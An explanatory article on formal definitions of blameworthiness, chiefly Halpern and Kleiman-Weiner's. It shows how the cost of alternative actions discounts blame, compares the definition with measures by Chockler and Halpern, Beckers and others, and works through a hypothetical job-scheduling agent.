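# How the cost of alternative actions enters formal definitions of blameworthiness

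## What the definition measures and the concepts it uses

The degree of blameworthiness is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much blame an agent deserves for a particular outcome of its action. Formal definitions of blame are few and recent. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) proposed one that applies to artificial agents as well as to people. They regard their definition as new because it assigns blame for one outcome at a time and takes into account what acting differently would have cost the agent.

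The second feature comes from a case in which Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob did nothing, and Tom died. Few people would blame Bob, but a definition based only on whether he could have changed the outcome would assign him the highest possible degree of blame. Tom was certain to die if Bob did nothing and certain to live if Bob sacrificed himself, so the difference between the two probabilities of death is 1, the maximum.

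Someone who could have saved Tom by pressing a button could have changed the outcome to exactly the same extent as Bob, so a measure based only on that extent must give them the same score. To distinguish them, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also consider the cost of the alternative, where an alternative is another action the agent could have performed in the same situation. The cost may be mental effort, time, emotional strain or, as for Bob, death. Their definition multiplies the extent to which the agent could have changed the outcome by a factor that shrinks as the alternative's extra cost grows.

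Both quantities depend on what the agent believes. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019), a follow-up that extends the definition to groups, describes them as the agent's beliefs about its ability to affect the outcome and about the cost of doing so. Making this precise requires a way to represent what would happen if the agent acted differently and how uncertain that is.

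### Causal models and beliefs held before acting

A causal model is a set of variables and equations used to work out what would happen if a variable, such as an action, were set to another value. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, the approach goes back to statistical work in the 1920s, especially by the biologist Sewall Wright, and has since drawn on computer science, econometrics, epidemiology and philosophy.

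Consider a scheduling agent, a program that decides when computing jobs run. It has a job that may interrupt a hospital's booking system. It can run the job now, ask a human operator first, or wait until night. (The example is hypothetical, and the calculations on it, here and further on, come from none of the published papers.) A causal model of this situation needs a variable A for the action, with three possible values, and a variable O for the outcome, which is 1 if the job interrupts the booking system and 0 if it does not. It also needs some background conditions that the model takes as given: how much spare capacity the system has, and what the operator would say. Researchers call a full specification of such conditions a context. The equation for O then gives the result of each action in each context. Suppose the agent considers four contexts possible:

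| Context | Probability | Run now | Ask operator first | Wait until night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spare capacity at any hour | 0.2 | interruption | interruption | interruption |
| Busy by day; operator would approve the job | 0.3 | interruption | interruption | none |
| Busy by day; operator would postpone the job to the night | 0.3 | interruption | none | none |
| Ample capacity at all hours | 0.2 | none | none | none |
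| **Chance of interruption** | | **0.8** | **0.5** | **0.2** |

Reading across a row means performing an intervention, which sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the other equations and the context unchanged. In notation, [A ← wait](O = 0) means "if the agent waited, there would be no interruption". An intervention overrides whatever normally determines the agent's choice, so it lets us compare two actions on the same day. Looking up what usually follows each action may instead compare different kinds of days. If the agent tends to run jobs at once only on quiet days, its logs would contain few interruptions after immediate runs because the days were quiet. The outcome can be any combination of statements about the variables, such as "the booking system goes down and no operator knows about it".

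The probability column comes from the agent's epistemic state, meaning the probabilities it assigns, before acting, to the causal models and contexts it considers possible. These can reflect uncertainty about the circumstances, such as whether the system is busy today, and about how the world works, such as whether this kind of job slows the system down at all. Each action's total at the bottom of the table is the sum of the probabilities of the rows in which that action leads to an interruption. Running now leads to an interruption in the first three contexts, so its total is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.8.

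Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also include a utility function in the epistemic state. It assigns a number to every possible combination of the variables' values, and they use it to calculate costs. Friedenberg and Halpern omit the utility function and assign an expected cost directly to each action. In the scheduling agent example, running now costs 0, asking the operator costs 5 and waiting until night costs 30, in whatever units the agent uses for delay and effort.

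The probabilities should usually be the agent's own, but not always. A driver who has had several beers may sincerely think an accident unlikely, and a doctor who never read the warnings supplied with a drug may sincerely think it safe for a patient with a heart condition. In both cases Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would set the agent's actual beliefs aside and, for the doctor, use the probabilities he would have had if he had read the literature. The formula is flexible because it accepts any probability distribution, but someone must first decide which beliefs were acceptable, and that decision is part of the moral judgment. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that people will disagree widely about what a reasonable person's probabilities would be.

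### Blameworthiness, causation and intention

The score depends only on beliefs held before the action, so luck cannot change it. If the scheduling agent runs the job now and happens to be in the fourth context, nothing goes wrong, but its action is as blameworthy with respect to an interruption as if the hospital had lost a morning's bookings. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call blameworthiness "purely prospective" for this reason. They treat it as one of three components of moral responsibility, along with causation and intention.

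Actual causation is retrospective and concerns what really happened. Suppose that Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, while Billy stands ready to throw if she does not. The bottle would have shattered even without Suzy's throw, yet her throw is clearly the cause. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a definition of causation, developed by Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, that gets this result by holding some facts fixed. Billy did not in fact throw, and if we hold that fixed and suppose that Suzy had not thrown either, the bottle would be whole.

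The blameworthiness formula uses only the probability of the outcome under different actions and involves no such reasoning. In the conference version, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner wrote that a blameworthy agent must have thought its action might "cause" the outcome. The longer version uses "affect" instead, which fits the formula better. Both versions note that a different definition of causation could replace the one they use.

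An agent's intention is what it was trying to achieve. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have performed the action had the action not affected that outcome. In the trolley problem, an agent pulls a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people to a side track, where it kills one man. The agent did not intend his death, since it would have pulled the lever even if the side track had been empty. The agent is still fully blameworthy for the death in the formal sense, because the man would have lived if it had not pulled the lever.

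That sounds harsh, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that many people would call this agent responsible for the death but would not blame it. Friedenberg and Halpern similarly caution that their notion matches at best one of the ways people use the word "blame". Some psychological evidence supports keeping the notions apart, however. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite the psychologist Fiery Cushman, who found that people's judgments of how wrong an action was depend largely on the agent's state of mind, while judgments about punishment also depend on what the action caused.

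Under the definition, an agent can cause an outcome and intend it without being blameworthy for it, as in a case that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made famous. Jones poisons Smith, intending to kill him, and Smith dies. Unknown to Jones, a man named Black was waiting nearby, and if Jones had not used the poison, Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith instead. If the epistemic state assigns probability 1 to Black being willing and able to do this, then Smith was certain to die whatever Jones did, and Jones's degree of blameworthiness is 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this result. In their view, such certainty is unrealistic, and any doubt about Black's powers makes the degree positive.

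This reply has limited force, because a little doubt produces only a little blame. If Smith would have died with probability 0.99 anyway, Jones's degree of blameworthiness cannot exceed 0.01. The philosopher Sander Beckers raises a related objection in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023). He imagines two assassins who each believe that the other is certain to shoot. Neither thinks he can affect the probability of the victim's death, so neither is responsible under a definition that requires an agent to believe he can. Beckers considers this unacceptable. His own definition adds a tie-breaker. When two actions leave the outcome equally likely, an agent that caused the outcome is still responsible if it chose the action that was more likely to be the cause.

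The objection targets a definition that Beckers built himself from the 2018 paper's components. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't say how to combine the components, because they do not think it is clear. A judge who looked at all three would see that the assassin who killed the victim both caused the death and intended it. The problem is more serious for an agent that consults only its degree of blameworthiness. Beckers also leaves cost out of his restatement of the measure, keeping only the difference in probability. He considers an agent's costs relevant to blame and praise, which he regards as further judgments made after responsibility is settled.

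### An earlier measure without costs

In earlier work, Chockler and Halpern (2004, *Responsibility and Blame*) defined a related measure to reflect how responsibility can be shared among many people. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, each voter seems less responsible for the victory than if the result had been 6–5. The degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the action in question. In the 6–5 election, any one of the winner's supporters could have reversed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has degree 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides before a single vote became decisive, so k is 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. An action that did not cause the outcome has degree 0.

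Calculating this degree requires knowing all the facts. For an agent who is uncertain, Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame, which is the expected degree of responsibility given the agent's epistemic state. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, one with live bullets and nine with blanks, and nobody knows who has the live bullets. After the prisoner dies, the marksman with live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10.

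Neither measure can explain why Bob seems blameless. Tom's death depended directly on Bob doing nothing, so k is 0 and Bob's degree of responsibility is 1. Because Bob knew this, his degree of blame is also 1. k counts changes to the rest of the world, and the formula has no term for what a different choice would have required of the agent.

Under this definition, alternatives matter only in whether any of them would have prevented the outcome. In the two middle rows of the scheduling example's table, some other action would have prevented the interruption, so running the job now has degree of responsibility 1. The degree is 0 in the top row, where no other action would have prevented the interruption, and in the fourth, where there is no interruption. The degree of blame is therefore 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, whether waiting until night costs 30 or nothing. It would also be 0.6 if the agent had no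 operator to ask.

Chockler and Halpern write that their definitions leave out intentions and alternative actions "by design", although both seem necessary for moral questions. Their example is President Truman, who was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Whether his decision was morally reprehensible depends on what else he could have done and what the results would have been. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for what they had defined.

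### A measure that artificial agents can apply to themselves

The 2018 definition is meant for practical as well as theoretical use. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner argue that AI agents will need a way to evaluate moral responsibility, and they mention driverless cars, nursing-home robots and software assistants. In the abstract of a seminar talk on the joint work, listed under the University of Toronto's *Perspectives on Ethics*, Halpern says formal definitions are necessary "in order for AI agents to apply these notions". Friedenberg and Halpern also want to help people design autonomous agents that behave morally.

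For Beckers, a definition used to judge an AI system's decisions afterwards must not assume too much about what an agent is. For current systems, he accepts that an action is under the agent's control whenever it results from the correct operation of its program. If the system is to use the definition while deciding, he adds, the definition must also be in a language that programmers can implement.

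Blameworthiness suits the second use better than causation does, because an agent can assess how blameworthy each available action would be before it acts, but can determine what an action caused only afterwards. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore expect autonomous agents to focus on the prospective parts of their framework, "especially blameworthiness". Given the agent's epistemic state, computing blameworthiness also takes only polynomial time in the number of actions and possible situations, whereas deciding whether an action was an actual cause is in general much harder.

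Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that agents do not simply "have" the complete probabilities and utilities that make up an epistemic state, and that constructing them takes considerable computation. An agent that scores its own options will often have to estimate for itself how likely each alternative is to prevent the harm and how much it would cost.

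## Comparing the action with each available alternative

To calculate how blameworthy an agent is for an outcome, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare what it did with the other actions it could have performed, one at a time. Each comparison gives a probability difference, written δ (delta), which is how much more likely the outcome was under the action performed than under the alternative. For an action a, an alternative a′ and an outcome φ,

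δ(a, a′, φ) = max(0, Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if a′)).

Both probabilities come from the epistemic state. For the scheduling agent, the chance of an interruption was 0.8 if it ran the job at once, 0.5 if it asked the operator and 0.2 if it waited until night. The probability difference against waiting is therefore 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the difference against asking is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If all three actions cost the same, the agent's degree of blameworthiness is the larger of these two numbers, 0.6. (Costs change this result, but the calculations in this section leave them out.)

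The subtraction compares the actions' total chances of causing the outcome, regardless of which contexts those chances come from. Suppose the agent must choose between two servers, knows that one of them is about to fail, and has no idea which. Either choice has a 0.5 chance of causing an interruption, so δ is 0 and the agent is blameless whichever server it picks. But if an interruption follows, the choice caused it, because the other server would have worked. Chockler and Halpern's older degree of blame is 0.5 for either choice. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes the degree of blameworthiness as the expectation of an actual-causation quantity, which fits the older measure better.

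### Negative differences and the maximum

If the agent had waited until night, the subtraction would give −0.6 against running the job at once and −0.3 against asking. The definition replaces both with zero. A worse alternative is no reason to blame the agent, but it should not earn the agent credit either. Waiting therefore has degree 0. It still leaves a 0.2 chance of an interruption, but no other action would have made one less likely.

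Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat credit separately, as praiseworthiness, and measure it by comparing the action with a single default action, usually doing nothing, rather than with each alternative. Bob could always have shot Tom, so comparing with every alternative would give a probability difference of 1 for Tom's survival whenever Bob leaves him alone, and it would be strange to praise Bob for that.

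The blame score is the largest result across all the alternatives. An average would depend on how many useless options were on the list. For example, the average of 0.6 and 0.3 is 0.45. But the agent might also have been able to start the job at once from any of eight other terminals, each with the same 0.8 chance of an interruption. Those eight options have a probability difference of 0, so they would lower the average to 0.09, even though the agent did the same thing and had the same good options. The maximum would still be 0.6. However, the maximum ignores how many good options the agent passed over, so an agent that rejected ten safe options gets the same score as one that rejected a single safe option.

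If costs are left out, the maximum is the chance of the outcome under the agent's action minus the lowest chance the agent could have achieved. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, use the same subtraction to find the total responsibility that a group of agents can bear. In their example, a vehicle at a T-junction will certainly be late if it turns left and has a 0.2 chance of being late if it turns right. If it turns left, its responsibility for being late is at most 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, because it could not have avoided the remaining 0.2.

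A simpler method is to choose one alternative in advance. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) keeps the probability difference but always compares a policy under which an AI model passes only uncertain cases to a human with one under which the human decides everything. This is convenient when there is an obvious standard, but the result does not show whether a third policy would have been better than both. If the scheduling agent's action were compared only with asking the operator, the agent's score would be 0.3 instead of 0.6.

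### The alternative must change the outcome in question

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe an agent standing by a lever. If the agent does not pull it, six people die. If the agent does, five of them still die, but the sixth dies with a probability of only 0.2. If the agent does nothing, δ for the deaths of the five is 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent is not blameworthy for them. For the death of the sixth, δ is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the agent bears some blame for it, because pulling the lever would have made that death less likely.

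The score therefore depends on how we describe the outcome. It is 0.8 for "all six people die" but 0 for "at least one person dies", because five people die whatever the agent does. Someone defending the agent could truthfully say that it is not blameworthy for the fact that people died. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner still think it right to assess each outcome separately, and compare this to what a prosecutor does, who typically considers which outcomes a defendant is blameworthy for.

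Every available option may also leave an agent blameworthy for some outcome. Running the job at once gives the agent a degree of blameworthiness of 0.6 for an interruption, while waiting until night gives it a degree of 1 for the job being late. The formula does not determine how much worse an interruption is than a delay, so an agent that uses it to choose between actions needs another way to decide which outcomes matter and how much.

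### Which actions count as available

In a causal model, the available actions are the possible values of the action variable, and whoever builds the model chooses them. Because the score is a maximum, adding an alternative can never lower it. If the model of the scheduling agent leaves out waiting, the score falls from 0.6 to 0.3. If it leaves out asking as well, no alternative remains and the score is 0. If the original model also includes moving the bookings to a spare system first, which would have ruled out any interruption, the score rises to 0.8. In all these models, the agent runs the same job with the same 0.8 chance of an interruption.

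Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss how intention depends on which actions the model includes. In their example, someone performs an action because another person is holding a gun to his head. If the model contains only the action he performed, he had no choice, and under their definition he did not intend it. If the model also allows him to refuse and be shot, he did intend it. His degree of blameworthiness is likewise 0 for every outcome if the model leaves out the option of refusing. If the model includes that option, δ may be as high as 1, and only the cost of refusing can reduce the blame.

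Both models may excuse him, but in different ways. Leaving out an option excuses the agent completely, however much harm the option would have prevented, and a reader of the calculation cannot tell that anything is missing. If the option is included, someone has to put a figure on its cost, which others can dispute. This is a good reason to include every feasible option, however unattractive. Friedenberg and Halpern do so when they discuss fishermen who could lobby politicians for catch limits. They ask whether the fishermen could have lobbied and what it would have cost, but not whether the fishermen would have wanted to.

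What is feasible also depends on the moment we consider. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner take an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which a climber could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion. The thought upsets him so much that he lets go by accident. They argue that he had no alternative at that point, although he would have had other options if he had not become upset. Similarly, if the scheduling agent put off a decision until a deadline made it impossible to wait for the night, waiting would be an alternative in a model of that morning but not in a model of the last minute. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that their framework also works with strategies, which determine whole sequences of actions. If the alternatives are strategies, the comparison also includes the earlier delay.

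Options that the agent never considered are harder to deal with. If we use the agent's own causal models, an option it overlooked is missing from them and adds no blame. An agent could then lower its score by searching badly, whether or not anyone designed it to. The example of the doctor who did not read the warnings suggests a remedy. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use the probabilities the doctor should have had, and we could similarly use the list of actions that a competent agent would have drawn up. But no agent can list everything it might do, so we would also have to decide how long it should have searched.

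*If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024) describes a graded model from psychology, proposed by Petrocelli and colleagues in 2011, that predicts how responsible people will consider someone. It multiplies how easy it is to imagine the person acting differently by how likely the different action would have been to change the outcome, so an option that hardly anyone would think of counts for little. The model is meant to predict people's judgments, and it would make a poor rule for excusing agents because a bad habit could serve as an excuse. In Wu and Gerstenberg's example, it is hard to imagine a driver who always speeds driving slowly, so the possibility that he could have slowed down has little effect on his responsibility.

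### Outcomes that would have happened anyway

When an outcome is equally likely whatever the agent does, every probability difference is 0. Whether Frankfurt's case is an example depends on whose probabilities we use. Black is ready to make Jones shoot Smith if Jones does not poison him, but in many versions Jones has never heard of Black. Jones then believes Smith will live unless Jones poisons him, so the difference δ is 1 under Jones's own probabilities. Beckers analyses the case this way and concludes that Jones is responsible.

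Certainty about Black results in a degree of blameworthiness of 0, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner defend this result with an example they consider more realistic. Jones votes for Smith in an election, and the army will install Smith if he loses. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think it would be reasonable to assign Jones degree 0 for Smith's victory if the army were certain to succeed, but they add that, as with Black, nobody could be that certain.

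This example does not help much with the poisoning. A single vote rarely decides an election, so Jones's degree would be tiny even without the army. If his vote has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being decisive, and the army would fail one time in ten, his degree falls from 0.001 to 0.0001. Voting for a candidate is also usually innocent, unlike poisoning someone, and we may be willing to excuse the voter for that reason alone.

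Beckers's two assassins are a harder case because each knows about the other. For readers who find their certainty unrealistic, Beckers suggests imagining a member of a highly trained firing squad of ten. Replying that certainty is rarely justified hardly helps here. Suppose the marksman thinks each of the other nine independently has a 0.1 chance of failing to kill the prisoner. The chance that all nine fail is 0.1⁹, so his degree of blameworthiness for the death is one in a billion.

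### Beckers's definition and his combined degree

Under Beckers's definition, an agent is responsible for an outcome if its action caused the outcome and at least one of the following was true, given its beliefs:

- Some alternative would have made the outcome less likely.
- Some alternative would have left the outcome equally likely, but would have been less likely to cause it.

The first condition is the same comparison that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make, but without degrees. The second breaks ties, and it makes the assassins responsible because each of them can cause the death only by shooting.

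This requires a definition of causation under which holding fire does not cause the death. Beckers starts from the NESS definition, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Roughly, a cause completes a set of facts that guarantees the effect, either directly or through a chain of such steps. If the faster assassin holds his fire and the other one's bullet therefore reaches the victim, holding fire is a cause of the death under this definition, which Beckers calls absurd. He therefore also requires that some other action would not have caused the outcome through the same chain or any part of it. Shooting would have caused the death through part of the chain, so holding fire no longer counts as a cause.

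Beckers uses a bombing to explain why the chance of causing an outcome should matter only when two actions make the outcome equally likely. An assassin and his partner each control a switch connected to a bomb, which explodes if either switch is on. The assassin thinks there is a 0.6 chance that his partner will turn on the other switch. He turns on his own, which makes the explosion certain. The bomb has three detonators. The first works only if the partner's switch alone is on, the second only if the assassin's switch alone is on, and the third whenever the partner's switch is on. If both switches are on, only the third detonator works, so the assassin does not cause the explosion. If only the partner's switch is on, the assassin counts as a cause, because the first detonator works only while his switch is off.

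| The assassin's choice | Chance of an explosion | Chance that his choice causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on | 1 | 0.4 |
| Switch off | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Under an earlier definition by the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, an agent avoids blame by minimizing the chance of causing the outcome. The assassin did that by turning on his switch, so he is not blameworthy under their definition. Beckers finds this plainly wrong, since the assassin knowingly raised the chance of an explosion from 0.6 to 1. Under the probability difference, the assassin is blameworthy, as Beckers thinks he should be, with a degree of 0.4.

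To turn his definition into a degree, Beckers takes the action that makes the outcome least likely. If several actions tie, he chooses whichever of them is least likely to cause it. Calling this action b, the degree of responsibility of an agent that meets the definition is

d = [Pr(φ if a) − Pr(φ if b)] + α × max(0, Pr(a would cause φ) − Pr(b would cause φ)).

An agent that does not meet the definition has degree 0. The weight α sets how much the chance of causing the outcome counts compared with the chance of the outcome itself. The two measures give these results when costs are left out:

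| Case | Largest probability difference | Degree with weight α |
|---|---|---|
| Jones poisons Smith and has never heard of Black | 1 | 1 + α |
| Jones poisons Smith and is certain that Black would step in | 0 | α |
| An assassin kills the victim, certain that he will do so and that the other would have | 0 | α |
| The assassin turns on his switch and the bomb explodes because of it | 0.4 | 0.4 |

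Beckers's formula gives every killer in the four cases some responsibility. But no value of α makes the assassin who was certain as responsible as a lone killer, and with α set to 1, his degree is half as large. Beckers does not say how large α should be. His measure also depends on luck. An assassin whose bullet arrives too late did not cause the death and so is not responsible for it, although Beckers still considers his act blameworthy. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, whether the bullet arrives too late makes no difference.

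### Other ways to treat inevitable outcomes

The assassins get a low score because each may take the other's action as given. Heitzig and Hiller (2020), in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, generally do not allow this. They argue that other agents have free will, so beliefs about what those agents will do cannot justify an action. They want to prevent what they call dodging, in which an agent uses a calculation to avoid responsibility that it intuitively bears. On their view, an assassin would have to consider that the other might not shoot, in which case his own shot would decide the outcome.

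This closes the loophole, but it also rules out many ordinary predictions. The scheduling agent, for example, estimated how likely the operator was to postpone the job. Without that estimate, the chance of an interruption after asking could be anything from 0.2, if the operator would always postpone, to 0.8, if the operator would always approve, so the probability difference relative to asking could be anything from 0 to 0.6. Heitzig and Hiller conclude that none of the measures they tested clearly outperforms the others.

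Mu and Najib also avoid relying on beliefs about other agents. To measure what an agent contributes to a group, they assume that everyone outside that group does whatever makes the bad outcome least likely. They then divide responsibility using the Shapley value, which averages what each agent adds to every possible subgroup. If two assassins both shoot accurately, each has a responsibility of 0.5, whatever they believed about each other. Mu and Najib do not claim to have formalized moral responsibility, but their method avoids the result that Beckers found unacceptable.

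Other researchers accept that sometimes nobody is responsible. Under the definition in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025), an agent is responsible only if it had an action that would have guaranteed prevention of the outcome, whatever the other agents did. Neither assassin had such an action. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) uses the term "responsibility gap" for situations in which no agent is responsible, and calls a decision-making procedure gap-free if at least one agent is responsible however the decision turns out. That may help someone designing a voting system, but a guarantee is a demanding requirement for an agent facing ordinary risks. If we treat the hospital's spare capacity like another agent's choice, the scheduling agent would not be responsible, because even waiting leaves a 0.2 chance of an interruption.

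Qi, Schölkopf and Jin consider an AI model that makes an error without passing the case to a human, when the human would have made the same error. They still assign responsibility to the AI and to whoever designed the mechanism for passing on cases. To justify this, they replace the real probabilities with those of an AI that always considers the possible benefit of asking the human. This resembles Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's reply about the army, but here it is a rule that the AI may not assume asking is useless, even when it is.

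Some evidence suggests that people hold someone less responsible when another person would have done the same thing. In three experiments, Wu and Gerstenberg asked participants how responsible craftspeople were for building a ship. Participants held a craftsperson less responsible when more people could have taken over the job and when those people were more likely to be available. *Corrigendum to 'If not me, then who?'* later reported that Wu and Gerstenberg had not randomly assigned participants to the versions about people and about physical objects. This weakens comparisons between the two versions, but the number of possible replacements varied from trial to trial within each version.

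However, building a ship is a good outcome, and the experiments concerned causal rather than moral responsibility. Wu and Gerstenberg point out that people also deny responsibility for immoral acts on the grounds that someone else would do them anyway. They cite an experiment by Falk and Szech in which more participants were willing to kill a mouse for money when trading in a market than when deciding alone. A measure that lowers blame for replaceable agents may match how people think but excuse immoral acts without good reason.

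Beckers leaves costs to later work, so his definition cannot excuse Bob for refusing to die for Tom. If doing nothing counts as a cause of Tom's death, Bob gets the highest possible degree, 1 + α.

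## Measuring the cost of an action and discounting blame by it

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner can excuse Bob because they treat his own death as a cost of saving Tom. To do the same in other cases, they need a number, c(a), for what any action a would cost the agent. This number must exclude the harm being judged, because the probability difference already accounts for it. They calculate c(a) from the agent's utility function, using only what they call action-cost variables.

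### Action-cost variables

Action-cost variables describe what performing an action involves for the agent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest asking whether the action is difficult or dangerous and whether it involves emotional upheaval. For Bob, the relevant variable is whether he survives. For the scheduling agent, we can use the effort it spends and the delay to the job.

However, the utility function assigns numbers only to worlds, which are complete combinations of the variables' values. Comparing the world in which the agent waits with the world in which it runs the job at once would mix the cost of waiting with the benefit of keeping the booking system running. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this by taking the world that the model produces and changing only the action-cost variables, giving them the values they would have had under another action. The agent's action stays the same,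 so the resulting world can be odd. In the scheduling example, the job runs at once and may interrupt the bookings, but the agent also suffers the delay of waiting until night. If the utility of this world is 30 lower than that of the original, waiting costs 30.

To write this down, let s be a causal setting, which is a causal model together with a context, and let w(s) be the world it produces. If C is the set of action-cost variables, let w(s, C ← a) be the world that results when we give the variables in C the values they would have if the agent performed a. With u for utility, the expected cost of a is

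c(a) = Σ Pr(s) × [u(w(s)) − u(w(s, C ← a))],

where the sum runs over all the causal settings that the agent considers possible. In other words, we work out how much utility the agent would lose in each setting through the action-cost variables alone, and then average these losses, weighting each by the probability of its setting. Anything that depends on the variables in C changes with them. If a late job triggers a contractual penalty, for example, the penalty is part of the cost even if only the delay is in C.

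Waiting until night delays the job equally in all four contexts of the scheduling example, so its expected cost is 30. Asking the operator costs 5 in effort, but it also leads to a delay if the operator postpones the job. Suppose this happens only in the third context, which has a probability of 0.3. If we include the delay, asking costs 35 in that context and 5 in the others, so its expected cost is 0.3 × 35 + 0.7 × 5 = 14. Both 5 and 14 are defensible. The calculations below use 5 because we don't count a delay ordered by the operator as a cost of asking.

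Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require the action-cost variables to meet two conditions in every causal setting s and for every action a:

- **u(w(s)) ≥ u(w(s, C ← a)).** Giving the action-cost variables the values they would have under a never raises utility, so no action has a negative cost.
- **u(w(s, C ← a)) ≤ u(w(s, V ← a)) for every subset V of C.** Leaving out some of the variables never makes an action look more costly.

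The condition on subsets prevents us from offsetting a cost with a benefit. Suppose that running the job at night also saves electricity worth 10 units. If C contains both the delay and the electricity, waiting costs 20. Leaving out the electricity would raise the cost to 30, which the condition forbids, so the electricity cannot be in C. (The empty set is also a subset of C, and changing no variables leaves the world as it was. The condition on subsets therefore already implies that no action has a negative cost.)

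These limits leave room for choice, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that "which variables count as action-cost variables depends in part on the modeler". One modeller might include only effort, and another might include both effort and delay. Both lists can meet the conditions, but if waiting takes no effort, its cost is 0 for the first modeller and 30 for the second. Even a modeller who knew an agent's utility function perfectly would still have to decide which of the agent's losses can excuse an action before calculating its cost.

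### Discounting blame by the extra cost

The definition of blameworthiness combines the cost with the probability difference δ. Relative to an alternative a′, the degree of blameworthiness of an action a for an outcome φ is

δ(a, a′, φ) × [N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)] / N.

The overall degree is the largest of these values over all alternatives. The term max(c(a′) − c(a), 0) is the extra cost of the alternative, or 0 if it costs no more than what the agent did. The fraction is the cost discount, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the mitigation factor. It is 1 when there is no extra cost and falls linearly as the extra cost rises. The cost parameter N must be larger than the cost of every available action, which keeps the discount above 0. The larger N is, the less a given extra cost reduces blame.

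If the scheduling agent runs the job at once, which costs 0, the two alternatives give these results:

| Alternative | δ | Extra cost | Discount at N = 100 | Result at N = 100 | Discount at N = 40 | Result at N = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait until night | 0.6 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Ask operator first | 0.3 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.285 | 0.875 | 0.2625 |

At N = 100, the agent's degree of blameworthiness for an interruption is 0.42, and waiting is the decisive alternative. At N = 40, the degree is 0.2625, and asking has become decisive. The main complaint against the agent is now that it failed to ask, although its beliefs and options are the same. To find where the switch occurs, we set the two results equal:

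0.6 × (N − 30)/N = 0.3 × (N − 5)/N.

This simplifies to 2(N − 30) = N − 5, so N = 55. At this value, both alternatives give about 0.27.

As N grows, both discounts approach 1, and the degree approaches 0.6, the largest probability difference. It is 0.582 at N = 1,000 and about 0.598 at N = 10,000. N must be greater than 30, the cost of waiting. Just above 30, waiting contributes almost nothing, but asking still gives about 0.25. The agent's degree can therefore be anywhere between about 0.25 and 0.6, depending on N. If there were no operator to ask, it could be close to 0. The low-cost option of asking limits how much the cost of waiting can excuse the agent, even though asking is much less effective at preventing an interruption.

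Bob has no low-cost alternative. Suppose his death would cost 1,000 and N is 1,001. His degree of blameworthiness for Tom's death is then 1 × 1/1,001, or about 0.001, while someone who could have saved Tom by pressing a button at no cost has degree 1. But if N is 10,000, Bob's degree is 0.9. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that we would not find Bob particularly blameworthy "if we take costs seriously", which here means choosing N close to the cost of his death. His degree can never reach zero, because N has to be larger than that cost.

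Cost can only reduce blame. If an alternative was safer and less costly than what the agent did, the discount factor is 1, however much less costly the alternative was. Someone who goes to great trouble to cause harm therefore gets the same score as someone who causes it without effort.

The cost of the action still matters, because it reduces the extra cost of the alternatives. Friedenberg and Halpern note that overfishing may be more costly for a fisherman who is more likely to get caught. If the scheduling agent incurred a penalty of 10 whenever it ran a job without asking during the day, waiting would cost only 20 more than running the job at once. At N = 100, its degree of blameworthiness would rise from 0.42 to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. This seems reasonable, since the agent would have had less to lose by waiting.

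Anyone who implements the formula should use the definition rather than the explanation printed after it. In that explanation, in both versions of the paper, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner write the discount with a plus sign and the two costs swapped. They state that it is at most 1, but in that form it is at least 1.

### The baseline for measuring costs

If no action may have a negative cost, the agent must perform a lowest-cost action in every causal setting. In any such setting, the context determines the agent's action, b. Giving the action-cost variables the values they would have under b changes nothing, because they already have those values, so b costs 0. Every other action must cost at least 0, so none can cost less than b.

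This is hard to reconcile with the paper's own trolley example. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's model, an outside variable determines whether the agent pulls the lever, so the agent pulls it in some contexts and not in others. They later consider a small cost to pulling it. In a context where the agent pulls the lever, setting the effort variable to the value it would have if the agent did nothing would raise the utility, which the condition forbids.

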